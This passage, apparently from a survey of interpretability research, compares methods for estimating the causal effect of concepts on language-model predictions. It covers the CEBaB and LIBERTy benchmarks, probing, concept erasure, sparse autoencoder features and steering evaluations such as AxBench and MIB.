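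They suspect that the correlation between colour and label distorted TCAV's scores. The way the score is calculated may have made this worse. It is the share of inputs for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the output by any amount, so a concept can get a perfect score even if the output is barely sensitive to it.

### Food, service and a false effect of 2.4 stars

The same mistake is easy to reproduce with restaurant reviews. Suppose a model gives a review 5 stars if it praises the food and 1 star if it criticises the food, and ignores the service. Half of the reviews praise the food and half criticise it. The reviews are also evenly split on service, and the two verdicts agree in 80% of reviews.

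| Food | Service | Share of reviews | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 40% | 5 |
| Good | Bad | 10% | 5 |
| Bad | Good | 10% | 1 |
| Bad | Bad | 40% | 1 |

Of the reviews with good service, 80% also have good food, so reviews with good service average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 stars. Reviews with bad service average 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 stars. Service seems to raise the rating by 2.4 stars, although its true effect on the model is zero.

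To adjust for food, we compare only reviews with the same verdict on food, then average over the two verdicts:

0.5 × (5 − 5) + 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0

A linear regression does this in one step. If we code good as 1 and bad as 0 and include both concepts, the best fit is 1 + 4 × food + 0 × service. If we leave out food, the best fit is 1.8 + 2.4 × service, and the false effect of service returns.

The adjustment requires a food label for every review, and some reviews in which the verdicts on food and service differ. If the verdicts always agreed, no calculation could separate their effects. A person could still create the missing case by taking a review that praises both and rewriting the sentence about the waiter as a complaint.

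### Fifteen thousand restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues produced many such cases by paying crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Each edit concerned one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. The worker had to make the review positive or negative about that concept, or remove any opinion of it, and leave everything else unchanged. Five workers then labelled each text for the concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the one the edit was meant to produce.

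The researchers trained several models to predict the star rating. They used only one text from each family of edits so that the models could not learn the effects by comparing versions. The next table shows the average change in rating when an edit turned a negative opinion into a positive one.

| Concept | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
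| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two columns as well aligned, and both do rank the concepts in the same order. But service affects BERT's predictions almost one and a half times as strongly as it affects people's ratings. Perhaps good service usually accompanied good food in the training reviews, and BERT learned to treat one as a sign of the other. A correct explanation of BERT must still use 1.42 as the effect of service, even though 0.98 is closer to how people rate restaurants.

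To score an explanation method, the researchers take each pair of texts and compare the actual change in BERT's five label probabilities with the change that the method predicts. The average distance between the two is the method's ICaCE-Error. They use three distances:

- Cosine distance compares only the directions of the changes. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones.
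- Norm difference compares only their sizes.
- L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which depends on both.

Suppose a model has two labels and the actual change is (0.3, −0.3). A prediction of (0.1, −0.1) has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.28. A prediction of (−0.3, 0.3) has a norm difference of 0 even though it points in the opposite direction. Its cosine distance is 2 and its L2 distance is 0.85.

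The errors below are for BERT with five star ratings. Lower is better.

| Method | Source of the predicted change | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random sets of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approximate counterfactual | BERT's output for another customer's review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Difference between the average outputs for the two values of the concept | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
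| S-Learner | Regression of BERT's output on all four concepts | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | BERT's sensitivity to a step in the concept's direction | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| INLP | Repeated null-space projection of the hidden state | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | A retrained model that has lost the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley values for labelled concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

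The simple baseline is called the approximate counterfactual. To estimate how BERT's output for a review would change if the service were better, it finds another review with good service and otherwise the same labels, and takes the difference between the two outputs. CONEXP, TCAV, CausaLM and ConceptSHAP did worse than this baseline on all three distances. S-Learner was clearly better than the baseline on L2. INLP was about as good as the baseline on L2 and cosine distance, but much worse at predicting the size of a change.

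CONEXP makes the same comparison that attributes 2.4 stars to service in the example, while S-Learner adjusts for the other concepts. S-Learner's errors are lower on every distance measure, as the example suggests they would be. But S-Learner also takes each review's labels into account, which CONEXP does not, so the adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

TCAV's L2 score makes it look better than it is. Its L2 distance and norm difference are almost equal. This happens when a method predicts almost no change, because both measures are then about the size of the actual change. Such a method can beat random guessing on L2 without any information about which concepts matter.

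### What the test changed about ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP's predictions were further from the truth than random ones on both L2 and cosine distance, including for BERT. Its average cosine distance was never below 1.00 across four models and three versions of the rating scale, so it never predicted direction better than chance. But Abraham and colleagues had to alter the method to include it, and some of the changes probably made its predictions worse.

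The original method discovers its own concepts. Here the researchers needed estimates for food, service, ambiance and noise, so they replaced the discovery step with labelled examples, as in TCAV. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier to separate reviews that express an opinion on it from reviews that don't. Both positive and negative opinions counted, so the "food" direction indicates whether a review discusses the food, not whether the food was good.

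They also replaced completeness, a single figure for a whole dataset, with the surrogate's label probabilities for one text. They then used the Shapley formula to divide those probabilities among the four concepts and treated each concept's share as its predicted effect.

Finally, the adapted method isn't told which change to predict. For a review that praises the food, its prediction is the same whether the edit turns the praise into a complaint or deletes it. TCAV has the same limitation. This may explain much of the poor result on direction, because if a method gives the same vector for a change and for its reverse, the two cosine distances always average exactly 1. INLP isn't given the target change either, but it estimates the effect of removing an opinion, which usually moves the rating the same way as reversing the opinion.

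The test is therefore a poor guide to how well the concepts that ConceptSHAP discovers itself would have done. But it does reproduce the gap between predictive fit and causal influence in a new setting. The four labelled directions together had a completeness above 0.9 for every model, so someone who knew only the scores on those directions could predict the star rating nearly as well as the model. Yet the credit that ConceptSHAP assigned to each concept was useless for predicting the effect of an edit.

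ConceptSHAP also has no control for confounders. Only S-Learner and CausaLM do, and CausaLM still lost to the baseline.

### Other ways to estimate an effect

CausaLM, as Abraham and colleagues describe it, retrains the language model so that its hidden states no longer reveal a chosen concept. A second training task makes the model keep information about a concept that might confound the effect. The estimated effect is the difference in output between a classifier built on the retrained model and one built on the original. CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, and the retrained model may differ from the original in other ways. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the baseline and INLP did better partly because they work with the original model.

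A Causal Proxy Model has the same architecture as the original model and learns from pairs of original and edited reviews. It receives the original review with a special token that stands for a change, such as "food from negative to positive", and learns to produce the output that the original model gives for the edited review (Gao and Chen, 2024, *MCCE*). In the paper's experiments with BERT, the proxy had an average cosine distance of 0.56 when one of the four concepts was hidden, compared with 0.75 for the approximate counterfactual. But the proxy needs thousands of edited pairs for training, and it is another language model, as hard to understand as the first.

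Matching estimates a concept's effect without retraining or edits. To estimate how better service would change the model's output for a review, a researcher finds the most similar reviews with good service and compares the model's outputs for them with its output for the original. The CEBaB baseline is a simple version of this. Gat and colleagues (2023) developed a version that uses causal information to learn which texts to treat as similar. They also asked a large language model to write an edited version of the review, and on CEBaB this worked better than matching.

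### Texts from a known causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) questions that last result. It argues that people and language models both edit a review by making the smallest change that seems sufficient, so a benchmark built on human edits would reward a method for imitating the editor. It also argues that CEBaB is too easy, because its reviews are short and its four concepts hardly influence one another.

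Their alternative is to write down the causal model first and generate the texts from it:

1. A formula sets each concept from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise.
2. The researchers draw a persona (a few personal facts about the author) and a template (the outline of a text, in most cases taken from real examples).
3. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, persona and template. It always picks the most probable next token, so the same instructions should give the same text.
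4. For the counterfactual text, they change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

One of the three datasets consists of interviews with nurses, whose department comes from the formula

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

after rounding to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. Department 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. If the noise is 0.7, an African American man gets 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to psychiatry. Changing his gender gives 1.1, so the woman in the counterfactual interview works in intensive care. The researchers print an interview in which just this happens. The formulas are deliberate simplifications, and nothing depends on whether real hospitals work this way.

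| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical | 7 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 | 932 |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | Three levels of quality | 8 | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o only instructions.

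### The rankings

The error distance in this benchmark is the mean of CEBaB's three distances. Toker and colleagues add a second measure, order-faithfulness, for methods whose scores have no natural scale. Suppose that changing an applicant's education raises the probability of the top label by 0.3 and changing her age raises it by 0.1. An explanation that scores education 50 and age 20 gets the order right, even though those scores can't be read as probabilities. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that an explanation gets right, so random scores would get about half.

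The first two columns of figures in the table cover explanations of single texts, averaged over all five models and all three datasets. The last three columns show how well each method ranked the concepts by their overall effect. These figures are averages calculated from the published scores for the three trained models only, because the researchers did not test ConceptSHAP on the other two.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Ranking, violence | Ranking, disease | Ranking, CVs |
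|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Matching, untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual texts by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
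| LEACE (disease only, trained models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

"Untrained" here means without further training on the task. LEACE erases all linearly readable information about a concept from the hidden state. The researchers used it only for diseases, where a symptom can be absent, because there is no obvious way to erase an attribute like age.

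ConceptSHAP came last on all three datasets, and on each it did worse than a random ranking would on average. With T5 on disease detection, it ordered only 4 of the 21 pairs of symptoms correctly. But nine rankings are a small sample, and Toker and colleagues used the same adaptation as Abraham and colleagues, which replaces discovered directions with labelled ones.

The best matching method uses a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and treats two texts as similar if the model's hidden states for them are similar. Its lead over the other methods is largest when the model being explained is also a trained DeBERTa, where its error is 0.16. For GPT-4o its error is 0.48, only slightly lower than the 0.52 for matching on concept probabilities.

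This kind of similarity tends to push the estimated effects towards zero, because an encoder trained on the label tends to place texts with the same label close together. If most changes have little effect on a model, estimates near zero will also have low errors. The high order-faithfulness for DeBERTa, 0.88, suggests that the method does more than predict no change, but a baseline that always predicts zero would have made this clear.

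### Do language models write bad counterfactuals?

Editing text with Gemini is the kind of method that did best on CEBaB, but on this benchmark it has larger errors than any form of matching. Toker and colleagues conclude that such methods did well on CEBaB because they imitated human editors. Their results fit this explanation, but another difference between the benchmarks could also have caused the reversal.

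CEBaB's editors held the other concepts fixed, so its pairs show the direct effect of a concept on the model. LIBERTy's pairs show the total effect, which includes the effects of any other concepts that change as a result. When the nurse's gender changes, the department may change too, and this can change the output of a model that never uses gender. Gemini was told which concepts might need to change but was not given the formulas. An edit that changed only the gender would count as an error, even if it correctly showed that the model ignores gender.

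Which effect to use depends on the question. An applicant who wonders whether she would have done better as a man may want the total effect, which includes the influence of any differences in education. Someone who wants to know what the model responds to needs the direct effect.

The choice of prompt matters less. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for Gemini and used the one that separates concepts to keep from concepts that may change. They call it the best, but it ranks third of the four in their comparison on both error distance and order-faithfulness. It trails the top prompt by only 0.03 in error distance, which is too little to explain Gemini's poor results.

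Total effects also make the benchmark's results on bias harder to interpret. Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, which they attribute to the later stages of the companies' training. In the interviews with nurses, however, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did. It also responded strongly to department, which depends on race in the formula, so some of its apparent response to race may be a response to department.

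### Edits that change too much

Every comparison of this kind assumes that the two texts differ only in the intended way. CEBaB allows a check on this assumption because it includes 176 pairs of edits that began with the same review and the same goal. In most pairs, the ratings of the two edited reviews differed by no more than one star. That much variation is acceptable when averaging over hundreds of edits, but the average effect of restaurant noise on the rating is only 0.72 stars, so two edits with the same goal can differ by more than the effect being measured.

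Generated texts have a similar problem. Choosing the most probable token each time guarantees the same text for the same instructions, but any change in the instructions can alter the wording elsewhere in the text. In the printed interviews, the first nurse is called James, the second has no name, and the greetings differ. Any of these differences could affect a model's prediction.

Llama seems to have reacted to accidental changes in the wording of the interviews. Toker and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in label probabilities, so the effects of accidental changes can't cancel out. Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, from gender to years of experience. It would be a strange coincidence if such different concepts had nearly equal effects, but a constant reaction to rewording would easily produce these scores. Generating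 the same interview several times with different wording but unchanged concepts would show how large that reaction is.

### Artificial texts and missing concepts

Thirteen people checked a sample of the LIBERTy texts. They rated the plausibility of the counterfactual texts 4.4 out of 5 on average, and found 94% of the intended concept values in them. The CVs scored lowest, at 4.1 for plausibility and 85% for concept values. Where GPT-4o left out the concept that was supposed to change, the measured effect is too small.

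Toker and colleagues argue that artificial texts are good enough to compare explanation methods, since an explanation has to reflect the model's behaviour on whatever texts the model receives. This is a fair defence of the measured effects, but it is less convincing for the ranking of methods. Matching draws its candidates from texts that GPT-4o wrote with the same personas and templates, so close matches may be easier to find than among real CVs.

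A more basic limit is that someone has to choose the concepts. Gao and Chen show that an unlabelled concept can distort the estimates for the labelled ones, just as leaving food unlabelled distorts the estimate for service. When they hid two of CEBaB's four concepts instead of one, S-Learner's L2 error for BERT rose from 1.10 to 1.29. Their own method accounts for missing concepts by adding "pseudo-concepts", extra features of the hidden state that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts, and its error rose only from 0.99 to 1.02. Part of that advantage may come from a better general fit, because they subtract the model's actual output from the explainer's prediction, so any mismatch between the two counts as an error even if the estimated effect is right. The pseudo-concepts also have no names, so a reader doesn't learn which concepts were missing.

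*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as valid only for the concepts and causal model that its makers assumed. A benchmark would not include a shortcut, such as a news agency's name, that its designers hadn't thought of.

Methods that discover their own concepts are the hardest to test against known causal effects. Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy includes HI-Concept or any other such method. To test a direction that seems to represent weather, a researcher would have to assume that it does, then write reviews that mention weather and matching ones that don't. If the model's outputs didn't change, the direction might have no influence on them, or the label might be wrong and the edits might have changed something other than what the direction represents.

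## Does the same gap appear in probes and sparse autoencoders?

Researchers have found a similar gap between predictive fit and causal influence with two simpler tools, probes and sparse autoencoders. This suggests that the gap isn't just a side effect of ConceptSHAP training a decoder along with its concepts. In most of these experiments, they edit the language model's own hidden states and then run its remaining layers, so the results don't depend on a surrogate, unlike those from ConceptSHAP.

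### What a probe can show

A probe predicts a property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's hidden states. If the probe is accurate, the hidden states contain information about the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns against concluding much more than that. Researchers train the probe after training the model, and the model's own task plays no part in it, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property for its predictions.

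Even the claim that the model has learned the property needs checking. Belinkov describes two controls:

- Hewitt and Liang replaced the true labels with random ones, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. Non-linear probes were much better at this than linear ones, so their high accuracy may say more about the probe than about the hidden states.
- Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on texts that all had the same value of some property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could sometimes predict it from the hidden states anyway.

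Researchers have also reached different but compatible conclusions about whether probes find features that a model uses. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment made little difference to general text, but the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues found that probes don't always do so. A model may use some of the properties that a probe can read and ignore others, and we can't tell which it uses from the probe's accuracy alone.

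### Erasing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT. They trained linear probes for six properties of words, some of them grammatical, and erased each property from BERT's hidden states by removing the probes' directions with null-space projection. They repeated the projection until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

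Erasing many directions could harm a model regardless of what information they carry, so the researchers also erased the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common guess | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after erasing random directions |
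|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

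The gap is clearest for phrase boundaries. A probe can identify the start of a phrase far better than chance, yet erasing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the layer where they were erased.

The result changes a little when the word is hidden, as it is in most of BERT's training. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random erasures lowered accuracy by less than half a point. BERT may therefore make some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word.

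Elazar and colleagues also conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance, but the table gives weaker support for this claim. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, which left almost nothing, and random erasure did nearly as much damage. If we measure importance by the damage beyond that of random erasure, its rank correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.58 instead of close to zero. Both correlations are weak evidence about the general relationship because they cover only six properties, but the phrase-boundary result doesn't depend on either.

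Erasing a property may also remove related ones. As another control for this, the researchers gave BERT the true label of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the last step. Word accuracy returned to at least its original level for four of the six properties, and came close for the 45 parts of speech, at 92.7%. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other useful information too.

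Such related features can also make a probe fail on new texts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), the accuracy of a probe for harmful requests fell from 98.8% on familiar data to 7.5% on another dataset.

### Two directions for truth

Two probes can be about equally accurate and still find directions with very different effects. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple statements such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" in the language model LLaMA-2. They compared several ways to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, including:

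- Logistic regression, which adjusts a direction until it separates the two groups as well as possible.
- Difference in means, which subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones.

To test the directions, the researchers gave LLaMA-2 statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked for the label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a direction to the hidden states at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it for true statements. They then calculated

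effect = (D_after − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises D for false statements to 0.3. The effect is the increase divided by the original difference, or 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the change left D the same, and 1 means it raised D for false statements to the value for true ones. The formula for true statements is analogous.

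| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13 billion parameters, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and countries | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| "x is larger than y" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
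| "x is larger than y" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

In the smaller model, the difference in means had a much larger effect, although Marks and Tegmark report very similar accuracies on the Spanish statements for all their probes. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on those statements but reduced their effect.

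The earlier example of two brain sensors helps explain the difference. The best weights for reading the signal were (1, −1), but the signal reaches only sensor 1, so its pattern is (1, 0). To raise the decoder's output by one unit, we can shift the recordings by (1, 0) along the pattern or by (0.5, −0.5) along the weights. A system that uses only sensor 1 would respond half as much to the shift along the weights. Logistic regression finds something like the weights, and the difference in means finds something like the pattern.

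The gap between the methods was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, and logistic regression sometimes had the larger effect. We can't tell from two sizes of one model whether the gap generally shrinks with scale, but results from small models may not apply unchanged to larger ones.

Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from the difference between likely and unlikely text, and it seemed to do the reverse, affecting the labels without predicting truth well. Its effect in the smaller model was as high as 0.70, although such probes did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false datasets. But likelihood and truth were almost perfectly correlated for the Spanish statements, so this isn't a clean example of influence without predictive fit.

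### How a feature gets its name

A probe needs labelled examples for each property, while a sparse autoencoder finds thousands of features without labels. Researchers usually name a feature by giving a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and having it describe what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

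Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly a hidden state activates the feature, and the decoder vector is what the active feature adds to the rebuilt hidden state. The texts that activate a feature depend on its encoder vector alone, so a label based on them describes the feature's inputs. The effect of strengthening the feature depends on its decoder vector and on how the model's later layers respond. Strengthening a feature called "weather" therefore won't necessarily make the model write about the weather.

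### Measuring impact on free text

With a classifier, researchers can compare the probabilities of a few labels before and after a change. Marks and Tegmark could make a similar comparison because their model chose between two words. A model that writes freely chooses among thousands of tokens at each step, and each choice affects the text that follows.

For a single token, one can compare the whole distribution before and after the change. Elazar and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

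D = Σ_w p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of the word w before and after the erasure. D is zero if the probabilities don't change. When BERT could see the word, D was 0.01 for phrase boundaries and 3.21 for the 12 parts of speech, so erasing phrase boundaries hardly changed even the probabilities.

For longer texts, researchers often use steering, in which they strengthen a concept's direction while the model writes and check whether the concept appears. This shows whether the direction can produce the concept, while the removal tests used for classifiers show whether the model depends on the direction. Steering scores and label-flip rates therefore measure different kinds of impact. For example, if ten features carry the same information, each may be good for steering even though removing any one of them changes little. Strong steering can also put the model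 into a state that no text would produce.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether directions that detect a concept well also steer the model well. They sampled 500 concepts from the published feature labels for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts expressing each concept. The test set also included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

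The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. To test steering, the researchers added the concept's direction to the Gemma models' hidden states while the models answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

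| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the difference in means detect concepts almost equally well, but the difference in means scores more than twice as high at steering. This supports Marks and Tegmark's finding across many more concepts, though both steering scores are low.

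The two rows for sparse autoencoders differ in how the features were chosen. Features chosen by their published labels were poor detectors, perhaps because the labels were wrong, so the researchers also used the training texts to find the feature that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering became slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for both detecting and steering a concept. It detects concepts about as well as a probe and steers far better. The steering result is expected because ReFT-r1, like HI-Concept, is trained to influence the output, which is what a steering test measures. Asking the model to include the concept still steered it best, but we learn little about its hidden states from that result.

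### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong features. To see which words a feature promotes, they send its decoder vector directly to the model's final word-prediction step and keep the top 20 tokens. They then calculate two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
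- The output score measures how far strengthening the feature raises the best-placed token on the list after a neutral phrase, "In my experience,".

The output score is the change in (1 − r/V) × p when the feature is strengthened, where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it more made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consisted of forms of the word "hair", and strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

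Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in each layer of the two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to score high on input, and those in the last third tended to score high on output. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both. Very few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that go with the concept, such as "lenses" for "contact".

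The researchers then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model and left out features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
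| LoRA (further training of a small set of added weights), Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, based on comparing their filtered features with the scores of Wu and colleagues. But their unfiltered features already scored higher than those of Wu and colleagues, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. Compared with their own unfiltered features, filtering improved scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

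Filtering also makes the task easier, because each feature in the test belongs to one concept and rejecting a feature removes its concept from the average. The output score helps predict which features will work, but a user who wants to steer towards a rejected concept still has no good feature for it.

### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the features' labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They counted a feature as matching a post if it was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens, and looked for the tag that each feature predicted best. They then steered the larger Gemma 2 model with the best-matching features.

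Jørgensen and Hansen's matching score penalizes false alarms heavily. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Feature A is active on 80 of them and on 20 other posts, while feature B is active on 50 of them and no others. The ordinary F1 score, which balances missed posts against false alarms, is 0.80 for A and 0.67 for B. Their version counts each false alarm about ten times as much in this example, which lowers A's score to 0.42 and leaves B's unchanged. The method therefore favors features that are rarely active outside their topic.

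On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in Wu and colleagues' tests, but not as well as prompting. The full method also required a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen call this surprising, because the remaining steps used only correlations between features and tags.

This result limits what we can conclude from AxBench. A feature that detects a concept well sometimes does influence the output, and choosing features by predictive fit can work. This may be because a text about baseball usually stays on baseball, so connecting a feature that recognises the topic to words about the topic helps a model predict the next word. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a feature that recognises the word "primary", since the next word is rarely "primary" again.

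But these scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a general list. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them too. The results show that many well-chosen topic features have an effect, but they don't show that a typical feature does what its label suggests.

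*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the common practice of picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour was not the best choice for steering across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions were close to a probe's direction often steered about equally well. The paper connects this with feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder spreads one concept over several features. Splitting would also make removing any single feature look unimportant.

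### Swapping one variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether changing a feature has the specific effect its supposed meaning implies, not just a large effect. The four tasks are completing sentences with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters.

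One question states that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with "brown" as option D. Suppose another version lists "brown" as option A. A researcher can test the claim that a certain feature stores the position of the right answer by copying the feature's value from the second version into the model's hidden state for the first. If the claim is correct, the model should now answer A. As in resample ablation, the new value comes from a real prompt, so the altered state is less likely to be unnatural.

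Sparse autoencoders are meant to replace neurons with more meaningful units, but their features did no better on this test than individual neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the directions from examples of such swaps. It is therefore trained for the effect that the benchmark measures, but this advantage doesn't explain why sparse autoencoders failed to beat neurons.

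*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, non-linear methods brought substantial improvements in locating such variables. These gains are hard to interpret, given what Sutter and colleagues showed about flexible mappings. The benchmark's private test set makes it harder to succeed by memorising examples, but a powerful mapping might still carry out part of the computation itself, so a high score needn't mean that the model stores the variable in that form.

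### When editing features works

Researchers have also changed models' behaviour in useful ways by editing named features. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge (cited in Arad and colleagues). Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code (cited in Wu and colleagues). In that work, sparse autoencoders achieved the best trade-off between preventing the unwanted behaviour and preserving the model's other abilities.

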